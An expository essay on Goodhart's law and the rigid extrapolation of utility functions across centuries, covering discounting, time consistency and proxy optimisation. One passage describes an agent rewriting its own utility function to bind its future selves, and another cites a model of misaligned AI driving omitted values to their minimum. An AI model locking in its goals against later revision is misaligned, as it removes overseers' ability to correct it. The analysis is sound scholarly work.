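# Goodhart problems in extending a fixed utility function into the far future

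## What is a utility function, and why apply one to the far future?

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that someone prefers or that are better. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to compare actions whose results are uncertain or affect many people over many years. Most of the evidence for any particular function comes from ordinary life, such as how people insure themselves, how governments tax incomes, and how volunteers respond to bets in experiments. But climate economists use these functions to add up utility to the year 2300, and longtermist philosophers use them to reason about everyone who might ever live. Ethics, decision theory and welfare economics all bear on whether a function that fits household insurance is any guide to the distant future.

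### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she stays dry whether or not it rains, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities were 8, 4 and 2 instead, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. The spacing of the utilities therefore matters as well as their order.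 Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, changes no recommendation, so the zero point and the size of the unit don't matter.

The usual justification for assigning such numbers is a representation theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in 1944. If a person can rank any two lotteries, never ranks them in a circle, and meets two further technical conditions, then there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for one lottery than for another exactly when she prefers the first. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

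The theorem is no evidence that what a utility function ranks highly is good, because someone who coherently prefers that others suffer has a utility function too. It also doesn't show that the function's numbers measure anything in that person's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers have pointed out that the same preferences also fit a description in which the person does not maximise expected utility.

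For the far future, the theorem's most important limitation is that it starts from a complete ranking of every lottery in its domain, which nobody has ever supplied. An economist has only a finite set of observed choices, so she picks a family of curves and finds the one that fits those choices best. Many other curves fit the same choices but differ elsewhere. The theorem can't determine which curve is correct, because each describes preferences that a coherent person could have.

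### Three things called utility

In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome complains that economists use "utility" in two senses. In most of economic theory, it means the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. In judgements about policy, it often means how well her life goes. A third use concerns what is best overall. In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), Broome argues that betterness itself obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function can represent which outcomes are better without representing anyone's preferences. The three senses can differ for a smoker who wants to keep smoking. Smoking has higher utility than quitting as a representation of his preferences, but probably lower utility as a measure of his welfare, and what is best overall also depends on the people who breathe his smoke.

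A utility function drawn from a person's choices need not measure how good things are for her. In one of Broome's examples, the goodness of a person's day is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. If the utility function drawn from her choices also measured her good, an hour for certain would have to be exactly as good for her as an even gamble between two hours and none. Broome finds that implausible, since the risk may itself be bad for her. Kenneth Arrow had made a related point in 1951. If we square the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, we can describe the same person, making the same choices, as maximising the expected square root of her utility on the new scale, so we cannot tell from her behaviour which scale matters ethically.

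John Harsanyi disagreed. He held that these utilities express the importance people attach to their various needs and so belong in ethics. Broome thinks this argument relies on the meaning of a word, though he grants that Harsanyi's own work contains a much better argument. The dispute matters for long-run calculations because economists infer numbers from people's choices about risk and use them to value the consumption of future people.

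### Adding up over time

The calculation itself is short. Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, builds up the version that most of the literature uses:

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

In words, total value is the sum over all dates of the date's weight times the number of people alive times flow utility. Flow utility, u, is the utility of how things are at one moment. Here it depends on c, consumption per person, a single figure that covers market goods and, where economists can estimate a price, things like clean air. The weight Δ(t) usually shrinks at a steady rate δ, so Δ(t) = e^(−δt). δ is pure time preference, the rate at which later utility counts for less only because it is later. If δ = 0, all dates count equally.

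Greaves acknowledges that the formula omits inequality between rich and poor at any one date, as well as the interests of other species. It also treats population size as given, so it does not address whether a larger population would be better than a smaller one.

The other parameter is curvature, η, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The standard form is u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of c when η = 1. One more unit of consumption is worth 1/c^η. Someone who consumes twice as much as another person therefore gets the same value from an extra unit if η = 0, half as much if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2.

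In a hypothetical village, 100 people consume 100 units each today, and a century from now 200 people will consume 400 units each. One gift would give every villager an extra unit today, and another would give every villager an extra unit in a century. The table shows the value of the later gift when the earlier one is worth 1.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | 2 | 0.74 |
| η = 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
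| η = 2 | 0.125 | 0.046 |

The factor of 2 comes from the later gift reaching twice as many people. Those people are four times richer, so curvature cuts each person's benefit to a quarter or a sixteenth. A pure time preference of 1% then multiplies the result by 0.37, or by about 1/22,000 over a thousand years.

Economists often use the Ramsey equation to combine the two parameters into one rate for discounting future consumption: r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives 1.4% a year. In 2008, William Nordhaus used 1%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5%. Preventing a million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $247,000 today at Stern's rate and about $6,700 at Nordhaus's. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much to spend on climate change almost entirely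 to this difference in rates.

Economists interpret the formula in different ways. *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (Kelleher 2024) distinguishes economists such as Stern, who choose δ and η on ethical grounds, from others who infer them from what governments do. Kelleher reads Nordhaus as using the function only as a mathematical device for finding an efficient outcome, one in which nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less, and not as a claim about which future is best. If Kelleher is right, philosophers who have attacked Nordhaus's discount rate as unfair to the unborn have misunderstood its purpose. They could still ask why policy should aim at that particular outcome, which Kelleher says Nordhaus never really defends.

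Pure time preference has long been contentious. Frank Ramsey, who helped to invent the model in the 1920s, called discounting future utility "ethically indefensible", and Paul Samuelson denied that the exercise had any bearing on ethics. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* recounts that within a few decades economists widely treated discounting at a constant rate as the only rational way to discount. Supporters of δ = 0 appeal to impartiality, arguing that curing a headache is worth the same in any year. Critics worry that a zero rate demands too much sacrifice. Arrow calculated that under some plausible-looking conditions it would oblige people to save over two thirds of their income for richer descendants. A higher η or faster technical progress would lower that figure.

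Curvature is where most of the fitting to data happens. The estimates that Greaves collects come from several places:

- Insurance purchases suggest an η between 2 and 4.
- A questionnaire about risky choices made on behalf of grandchildren gave a median of 2 to 3.
- British tax policy implied 1.97 in 1973–4, on the assumption that the government wanted every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. Data from the late 1990s implied 1.3 to 1.4.

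One can also ask people how much of the money they would accept losing in a transfer from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000. Accepting a loss of up to 40% implies an η of about 0.55, and accepting up to 80% implies 1.74.

These measure different things. In the standard model, a single η stands for aversion to risk, to inequality between contemporaries, and to inequality between generations. A person could easily hold strong views on one and weak views on another, although Harsanyi argued that attitudes to risk and to inequality are tightly linked. The model also takes η to be the same at every level of consumption, which Greaves says is "merely for mathematical tractability". This assumption is probably harmless when comparing next year's budget with this year's, but over a thousand years of growth the result depends almost entirely on it.

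### Who makes these sums

Climate economists have little choice but to consider the far future, because many environmental processes run on far longer time scales than economists are used to, as Heal observes in *Discounting*. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) estimates what emissions cost society, and *Technical Elements*, a guide to those estimates, describes projections of population, income and emissions out to 2300. The discount rate applied over such a span is a matter of judgement. Drupp et al. (2015) asked 197 experts for a long-term rate and got a median of 2%, with 92% comfortable somewhere between 1% and 3%. Even within that range, a dollar three centuries away is worth about 400 times as much today at 1% as it is at 3%.

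Growth economists use the same formula to ask how much a society should save. Longtermists apply it over the longest periods. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines strong longtermism as the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is how they affect the long-term future. The formula supports this view when δ is zero and the population stays large for a very long time, because the near future then contributes only a tiny share of the total. For example, if civilisation lasts a million years at a constant size and standard of living, the next century contributes one ten-thousandth of the value.

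Nick Bostrom concluded in "Astronomical Waste" that anyone who simply adds up wellbeing and is neutral about risk should put preventing existential catastrophe before everything else. Forethought does not dispute the size of the stakes, but it rejects an exclusive focus on existential catastrophe because values and institutions fixed this century could also shape everything afterwards. It adds that many moral views besides utilitarianism lead to strong longtermism. In any such sum, nearly all the value comes from circumstances that nobody has observed.

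### Outside the fitted range

A utility function in such a sum is a proxy, a measure or function that stands in for what people value. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, uses Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

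In 2009, for example, New Zealand's government told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary, says the point of such rules is to prevent inappropriately long waits. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals and found that all of them gamed the target by stopping the clock early or moving patients into short-stay units. Some of this was visible in the records. If times had been recorded accurately, about a tenth of the stays between 360 and 369 minutes would have been listed as exactly 360, but at one hospital the share reached 24%. The gaming grew after the target had already produced its real improvements, so anyone checking in the first year would have found that the measure was working.

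A utility function can go wrong in a similar way without anyone cheating. In one variety of Goodhart's law, the proxy fails because optimisation leads to conditions unlike those in which it was a good one. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows how quickly a utility function that fits choices over small stakes can become absurd over larger ones. Suppose someone, at any level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. If the curvature of her utility function explains the refusal, a dollar $11 above her present wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar $10 below it. She would also refuse the bet if she were $21 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh over the next $21, and so on. After a hundred such steps, she is only $2,100 richer, and an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth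 of what it was.

By the same reasoning, someone who always turns down an even bet of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even bet of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Rabin argues that people refuse small bets because they dislike losses as such, not because their utility function is curved. The function matched the small bets but was still wrong, and fitting it in this way to any number of small bets would not have revealed the error.

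However, there is some evidence that a function with sensible structure can predict choices somewhat beyond the data it was fitted to. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted several methods to the choices of some groups of experimental subjects and tested them on other groups. The task was to predict what sure sum a person would accept in place of a simple lottery. Flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed the economic theories within a group in most cases, but the theories transferred better to other groups. For prospect theory, a standard psychological model of risky choice, errors across groups were mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable, while the upper figure for one of the machine-learning methods was 6.42.

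The basic method assumes that the new group comes from the same pool as the old ones, and even the relaxed version needs some known relation between them. A fresh set of volunteers meets that condition well enough, but people in the year 3000 may not. The machine-learning methods did worse mainly when the lotteries changed, and hardly worse when different people faced the same lotteries, which suggests that unfamiliar circumstances are a harder test than unfamiliar people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) calls for more evidence on how broadly the theories' advantage holds even in present-day data.

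Rigid extrapolation means applying a utility function fitted to present preferences, unchanged, to all later dates and circumstances. The function used in the long-run calculations is estimated from the insurance policies, tax schedules and questionnaire answers of people living now or recently, but it is applied to people who may be thousands of times richer, with technology nobody has used and wants nobody has had yet. When is this extrapolation legitimate, and what goes wrong when it is not?

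## What does it mean for a utility function to be timeless?

Anyone who applies today's utility function to the year 3000 assumes that the function is timeless in some way. "Timeless" can refer to at least four properties, and people often use an argument for one to support another.

### Four properties

Let a history h = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) list everything that happens in each year. In the weakest sense, a utility function is timeless if it ranks whole histories rather than separate moments, assigning one number U(h) to the entire list. For example, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* mentions people who prefer a rags-to-riches life to a riches-to-rags one. The two lives might contain the same good and bad years in a different order, so only a function of the whole list can rank one above the other. In this sense of timelessness, discounting utility for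 arriving late makes no sense, because if someone cares less about later events, her U already reflects that.

The other properties are easiest to state for a function that adds up utility over years, U(h) = Σ w(t) · u(xₜ, t), where w(t) is the weight of year t and u(xₜ, t) is flow utility in that year.

Impartiality between dates means w(t) = 1 for every t, or δ = 0 in the notation of the Ramsey equation. Restoring a blind person's sight for a year then counts as much in 2130 as in 2030.

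Constant flow utility means u(x, t) = u(x, s) for any two years t and s. If a year spent alone scores three points less than a year in company today, it also scores three points less in the year 3000, whatever people are like by then.

Finally, the ranking may be independent of when the agent consults it. If U(h; τ) is the function she uses in year τ, then U(h; τ) ≥ U(h′; τ) exactly when U(h; σ) ≥ U(h′; σ), for any two years τ and σ. A forester who in 2030 wants oaks rather than pines standing in 2100 still wants them in 2070. This is the basic meaning of a timeless utility function, and economists call it time consistency.

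Impartiality and constant flow utility are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a planner values outcome x in year t at 0.95^t · u(x). This could mean that her flow utility is constant and her weights fall by 5% a year, or that her weights are equal and her flow utility shrinks. Every choice she makes today fits both descriptions, so calling her a discounter requires an independent standard for flow utility, such as how well people's lives go.

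A function can rank whole histories and have none of the other three properties. Suppose a woman values only films in odd-numbered years and only plays in even-numbered ones, and each is worth one point. In any year, she gives that year's enjoyment full weight and every later year's enjoyment half weight. She can rank any two complete histories that are still open to her. But her flow utility is not constant, since a film is worth a point in 2031 and nothing in 2032. She is not impartial, since in 2030 she prefers two plays that year (2 points) to three films the next (1.5). Her ranking is not timeless either, since in 2030 she prefers three plays in 2032 (1.5) to two films in 2031 (1), but in 2031 she prefers the films (2 against 1.5).

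### Changing one's mind as the date approaches

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who is free to reconsider her plans will keep to them, even if nothing unexpected happens. In his model, a person in year τ maximises

∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

where C is consumption. The weight λ depends only on how far away a date is, while u can depend on the calendar. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September. If he values it because that day is his birthday, its importance doesn't change as the day approaches. If he values it because the day is near, its importance grows.

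Strotz proved that plans are safe from revision only if λ shrinks at a constant rate, making it an exponential function, k^t. When the present moves forward a year, every future weight changes by the same factor, so the ratios between the weights stay the same. For example, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957. Not discounting at all also meets this condition, because zero is a constant rate.

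Under hyperbolic discounting, by contrast, the weight is 1/(1 + rt), so the discount rate falls as t grows. Suppose a government must choose between a project that yields 100 units of utility in year 50 and one that yields 140 in year 60. The table compares a hyperbolic discounter with r = 5% and an exponential discounter who takes off 3% a year.

| Year of decision | Hyperbolic: 100 in year 50 | Hyperbolic: 140 in year 60 | Exponential: 100 in year 50 | Exponential: 140 in year 60 |
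|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 21.8 | 22.5 |
| 45 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 93.3 | 100 | 103.2 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans for the larger project, becomes indifferent in year 45, and then switches to the smaller one. The exponential discounter values the larger project about 3% more at every date.

Strotz described two ways for a person to deal with this. She can precommit, as people do when they join Christmas savings clubs with poor returns. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, though it cost him interest. Or she can plan consistently, choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow.

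An agent that can rewrite its own utility function can precommit more drastically. For example, an agent might give full weight to benefits within a year of now, half weight to benefits between one and 100 years away, and no weight to anything later. At the start of 2030, it compares 10 units of benefit in mid-2035 with 15 units in mid-2037. Both get half weight, so it prefers the 15 units, by 7.5 to 5. By the start of 2035, however, the 10 units are less than a year away and get full weight, so the agent will take them, by 10 to 7.5. This change of mind loses 2.5 units according to the utility function it has in 2030. The agent can avoid this loss by replacing the variable "now" in its utility function with the constant 2030.

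Whatever the date, an agent has a motive to make its future selves maximise its current utility function. By the standards of that function, a future self that maximises it will do at least as well as an equally capable one that maximises something else. Present and future selves can also resolve some conflicts through a bargain or an enforceable contract, as two people can, but rewriting the future selves' function removes the need for one.

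The rewritten function is timeless in the basic sense, but it is no more sensible than before. It permanently gives zero weight to everything after the start of 2130, so in 2129 the agent would accept any catastrophe due in 2131 in return for a trivial benefit. If the agent had waited until 2040 to rewrite itself, the cut-off would have been 2140. An agent's wish to freeze its utility function is therefore no evidence that the function gives the right weight to anything. Whether present preferences should bind people who want other things is a separate question.

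### Three conditions that come in pairs

Strotz assumed that people carry the same schedule of weights forward as time passes. Halevy (2015) made that assumption explicit in *Time Consistency* and separated three conditions. In the table, (x, t) means a payment of x in year t, and ≈ means indifference. The examples concern someone who, in 2030, is indifferent between $100 in 2040 and $150 in 2045.

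| Condition | (x, t) ≈ (y, s) in year τ if and only if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | (x, t + k) ≈ (y, s + k) in year τ | In 2030, she is also indifferent between $100 in 2050 and $150 in 2055 |
| Time invariance | (x, t + k) ≈ (y, s + k) in year τ + k | In 2040, she is indifferent between $100 in 2050 and $150 in 2055 |
| Time consistency | (x, t) ≈ (y, s) in year τ + k | In 2040, she is still indifferent between $100 in 2040 and $150 in 2045 |

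Halevy proved that any two of these conditions imply the third. Suppose, for example, that she satisfies time invariance and time consistency. By time invariance, in 2040 she will be indifferent between $100 in 2050 and $150 in 2055. By time consistency, she must already be indifferent between them in 2030, as stationarity requires. A hyperbolic discounter who restarts the same discount curve every year satisfies time invariance but not stationarity or time consistency. The agent that replaced "now" with 2030 gained time consistency by giving up time invariance.

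Most earlier experiments tested only stationarity, by asking people on a single day about nearer and more distant payments. But Callender points out in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that someone who prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, and also prefers $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, has not reversed any preference. She would reverse one only if she changed her mind as the year passed.

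Halevy therefore asked Canadian students to choose between a payment and a slightly larger one a week later, and asked them again four or five weeks afterwards. At least half of them were time consistent, but only three-quarters of the consistent students had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, so a curved discount function can't explain their reversals. Halevy suggests that unforeseen needs for cash explain some of the changes. Callender reports a similar pattern from rural Nigeria, where 43.4% of subjects were time inconsistent but only about half of those violated stationarity. Being short of cash was associated with inconsistent but stationary choices. These experiments cover weeks, not centuries, but they show that people can abandon a plan without having the kind of discount function Strotz warned about.

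Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, objects that Halevy's theorem tacitly assumes that preferences about one date are independent of what happens on other dates. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine but not two days in a row. You had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and know you will have some in nine days. You might then want wine today but not in ten days, which violates stationarity. Yet when the tenth day comes, you will still want no wine that day, so you are time consistent.

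The algebra is sound, but it assumes that "wine today" and "wine in ten days" are the same good at different times. Here they are different goods, because only one follows a dry day. When preferences range over whole histories, including the past, time consistency and time invariance no longer imply stationarity. Someone who cares about the shape of a history, such as whether things improve, can therefore keep to her plans forever without discounting at a constant rate.

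Groups face a related problem. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* explains that social preferences can't be stationary unless one person dictates them, but that they can be time consistent if the group gives up time invariance. If two people discount at 1% and 5% a year and average their discount weights, their joint rate starts at 3% and falls to about 1.1% after a century, because the impatient person's weights have almost vanished by then. If they start again at 3% every year, they will reverse their plans. Keeping the schedule they drew up in 2030 avoids this, but makes their discount rate depend on the calendar date. The paper argues that people's observed choices can't settle which approach a group should take, though it finds time-invariant social preferences often problematic.

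### Whether later should mean less

These consistency arguments can support discounting at a constant rate, but not any particular rate. Someone who discounts the value of everything by 5% a year, forever, satisfies all three of Halevy's conditions. She also ranks whole histories and has constant flow utility, and lacks only impartiality between dates.

That failure grows as the discount compounds. After a century, her weight is 0.95^100, or about 1/169, so she would rather spare one person from torture today than 168 people in a hundred years. After 100,000 years, her weight has more than 2,200 zeros after the decimal point. If she applies the same rate to the past, one person living in 1600 outweighs 1.2 billion people living in 2008. Opponents of pure time preference see this as discrimination against later generations.

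Some economists reply that people reveal a discount rate when they borrow and lend. If borrowers will pay $1.05 next year for $1 today, and lenders insist on it, then both value next year's money less. But a 5% interest rate does not imply a pure time preference of 5%. In Nordhaus's rate of 5%, four of the five percentage points came from diminishing returns to growing consumption. Lenders also want compensation for risk, and opponents of pure time preference accept discounting for either reason. Lenders are also mostly trading their own consumption, so their behaviour is little guide to how much strangers in the next century should count.

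Another reply is that people do not care about everyone equally across time. We could easily honour our ancestors' wishes, but we mostly don't. That may well be true, but the objection to pure time preference is about what people ought to want. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* suggests that a zero rate cannot be reached without criticising preferences themselves, whereas modern economists usually criticise only inconsistent sets of preferences.

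An endless future poses the most serious difficulty for impartiality. A player who enjoys a game, expects to play it forever, and never discounts the future will always give up another week of play for lessons that make her slightly but permanently better. She expects to lose a finite amount of enjoyment and gain an infinite amount, so she keeps taking lessons and never plays.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, found a deeper version of the problem when he proved that his form of stationarity, together with a few other simple conditions, implies impatience for at least some broad classes of endless consumption sequences. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, define this stationarity as follows: if sequences x and y both follow the same first year α, then αx is at least as good as αy exactly when x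 is at least as good as y.

A small example shows why. Let 1 be a good year and 0 a bad one, and take the endless sequences x = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and y = 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A fully impartial ranking treats them as equally good, since swapping neighbouring years turns one into the other. By stationarity, they remain equally good if a bad year is put in front of each. Putting a bad year in front of x gives y, so y is as good as y with a bad year in front. But putting a good year in front of y gives x, which is also as good as y. So it makes no difference whether a good year or a bad year comes before y, which is absurd.

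A paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* concludes that no utility function can rank all consumption paths, treat all dates neutrally, and satisfy the other reasonable conditions that economists had relied on. It avoids this problem by following Ramsey, who in effect left some paths unranked because they were clearly worse than the rest. Even with discounting, it matters which paths the function has to rank. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that Koopmans's conditions had an effect he did not foresee: they forced utility to be bounded, meaning that it could never exceed some ceiling. They remove the ceiling by excluding paths whose discounted utility is infinite or undefined.

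None of this is an argument for discounting a long but finite future. An impartial planner can add up utility over a billion years. How demanding that sum is depends partly on how fast resources grow.

### Making changes of taste disappear

The remaining property, constant flow utility, can be made true by definition, even if people's wants change. We do this by including tastes in the description of the outcome. Suppose people in 2030 prefer tea to coffee, and people in 2130 prefer coffee to tea. A tea lover with tea and a coffee lover with coffee each score 2, and either of them with the wrong drink scores 1. This function is the same in both years. The same method works for any change of taste, and it also lets us treat Strotz's birthday champagne as a different good from ordinary champagne.

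In a related argument, George Stigler and Gary Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977) argued that economists should treat underlying tastes as stable and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and accumulated experience. In their account, someone who grows fonder of music still has the same tastes, but her past listening has taught her to get more from each hour. This is a substantive hypothesis because Stigler and Becker have to explain what changed and how it affects behaviour, whereas a function that takes tastes themselves as an input doesn't require such an explanation.

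When a fixed utility function takes people's tastes as an input, their present choices no longer reveal the function. Suppose we add 5 points to the score of every coffee lover, whatever they drink. Tea lovers still choose tea and coffee lovers still choose coffee, but a planner who maximises the new function should now turn everyone into a coffee lover. If we subtract 5 points instead, she should make sure that nobody ever becomes one. She can't learn which version is right by observing what people drink. She could ask tea lovers whether they would like to change, but they would answer with the tastes they already have. The function stays fixed only because it includes an unmeasured comparison between tastes, and over a thousand years that comparison may matter more than everything else in it.

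In a Manchester discussion paper, Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, takes the opposite approach. He lets utility change and holds only the discount schedule fixed, as governments do when new ministers with new priorities inherit the same official rates. In the version with a constant rate, the decision-maker in year a maximises

∫ δ^(t−a) · uₐ(c(t)) dt

over all dates from a onwards. Here δ is the fraction of value left after each year's delay and uₐ is the utility function of whoever is in charge in year a.

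Webb gives a discount rate of 2% a year as current American guidance. At that rate, ten years of an improvement starting now are worth about as much as 33 years of it starting in 50 years. Any later government that keeps the schedule must accept the same trade, even if it has a different idea of what counts as an improvement. Webb calls this time tradeoff invariance and proves that, under some basic conditions, it is equivalent to committing to a fixed schedule. A constant rate also requires the relative weight of two fixed calendar periods to stay the same as they approach. Britain's rates don't meet this requirement, because they fall from 3.5% for the first 30 years to 2.5% for delays of 76 years or more.

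Even a constant discount rate doesn't make the ranking of histories timeless in this model. Suppose a government in 2030 protects a forest for people in 2100. If a government in 2060 prefers farmland there, it will clear the forest, even though both governments discount at 2%. The utility function must also stay the same to rule this out, and Webb shows that within his framework it does so only if preferences satisfy full time invariance. He notes that Halevy's data were inconsistent with that condition except when the stakes were low.

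No government in Webb's model foresees the change. Each applies its own uₐ to every later date, which is rigid extrapolation, and each has constant flow utility within its own calculation. The 2030 government can therefore be perfectly consistent in using a fixed function to value the forest in 2100 and still be wrong about whether the forest will exist then.

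## How can maximising a fixed utility function defeat its purpose?

A government can be wrong about facts, such as whether its forest will survive, or about what makes the forest valuable. The second kind of mistake does more harm the harder the government pursues its goal. A utility function fitted to present choices omits some of what people value and slightly misrepresents how they value the rest. These errors do little harm when the function is used only to compare ordinary options. But a maximiser looks for the options with the highest scores, and those may be the ones with the largest errors.

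### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a planner estimates the value of many policies and picks the one with the highest score. A high score partly reflects a good policy and partly a lucky error, so the chosen policy is usually worse than its estimate. If true values and errors follow normal distributions with the same spread, a policy that scores 10 points above average is only 5 points better than average in expectation. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is often mild because policies with higher scores are still better in expectation. In this example, a policy that scores 20 points above average is expected to be 10 points better than average.

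Extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leads to unfamiliar conditions, can happen because the planner used a simplified formula that was accurate enough only in the range she had observed. It can also happen because the relationship between proxy and target itself changes. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so someone who has learned the rule for that layer perfectly will still mispredict the wind above it.

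Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its link with the target. For example, a builder who uses a model of wind speeds to choose windmill sites may build so many windmills that they slow the wind. Similarly, if good institutions make people both richer and happier, raising consumption by other means may do little for happiness.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals, like the New Zealand hospitals that stopped the clock early. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

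All four kinds of Goodhart failure can spoil a long-run plan. But noise, causal mistakes and cheating also occur over short periods, and a planner can often discover them by checking results. Extremal Goodhart matters most over a long horizon because the data that would reveal it don't exist yet. When a planner interpolates a value within the observed range, the observations on either side limit the error, but when the planner extrapolates beyond that range, only the assumed shape of the curve does.

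Two utility functions from the standard family, one with η = 1 and the other with η = 0.5, can be scaled to give nearly equal values for small changes from today's consumption. If someone becomes 25% richer, the first gives a gain of 0.22 and the second 0.24, a difference that few surveys could detect. If she becomes 10,000 times as rich, the gains are 9.2 and 198. A planner who uses the second function when the first is correct will overvalue that wealth more than twentyfold.

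### What happens to the things a proxy omits

A utility function can also omit things that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this for AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any maximiser. In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people value. True utility and cost both rise with every feature, and only states whose cost is within a fixed limit are possible. Each feature has a minimum value. The maximiser's proxy for true utility rises with some features but ignores at least one. Flow utility based on consumption is roughly a proxy of this kind, since it ignores whatever economists cannot price.

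Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if maximising the proxy leads the world to settle in one state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest value in that state. If such a feature were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without affecting the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes would then raise the proxy's value, so the original state could not have maximised it.

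Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The total value is highest, at 20, when each quantity is 5. If none can fall below zero, maximising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

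But driving a feature to its minimum is not always bad. Suppose value is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, neither feature can be negative, and the proxy is y. Maximising y sets x to 0, but the resulting state, (0, 5), also has the highest possible value. The theorem therefore needs a further condition to imply harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition called Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that reach that level within the cost limit is closed and bounded when the features' lowest values are ignored. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the cost limit or bring utility below that level. They proved that Compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is potentially disastrous, meaning that maximising the proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any given level or lower, provided that a feature the proxy omits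 can fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth (2026) argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. His main example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Value is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a value of 6.64. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3) and a planner maximises x alone. The table shows one path she could take, in which she uses up spare resources before she cuts y.

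| Stage | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spends spare resources on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cuts y to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cuts y to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Cuts y to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy helps at first, but by the last step the planner is giving up one unit of y for 0.08 of x, and she ends with less value than she had at the start. If the world had started at (2, 2), with a value of 4, the same end point would have been an improvement.

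Compactness is too weak to guarantee that maximising the proxy makes things worse than they were at the start, since it holds for both starting points. The planner who starts at (2, 2) benefits only because y can't fall below zero. If y could fall to −1, x would rise to 4.29 and the final value would be 3.29, which is worse than the start.

Requiring compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If no state has a utility below −10, then every state within the cost limit has a utility of at least −10, and the set of these states isn't compact because it extends downwards forever. Yet a lower limit doesn't prevent the problem. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks the states in the same way, and maximising x leads to the same corner.

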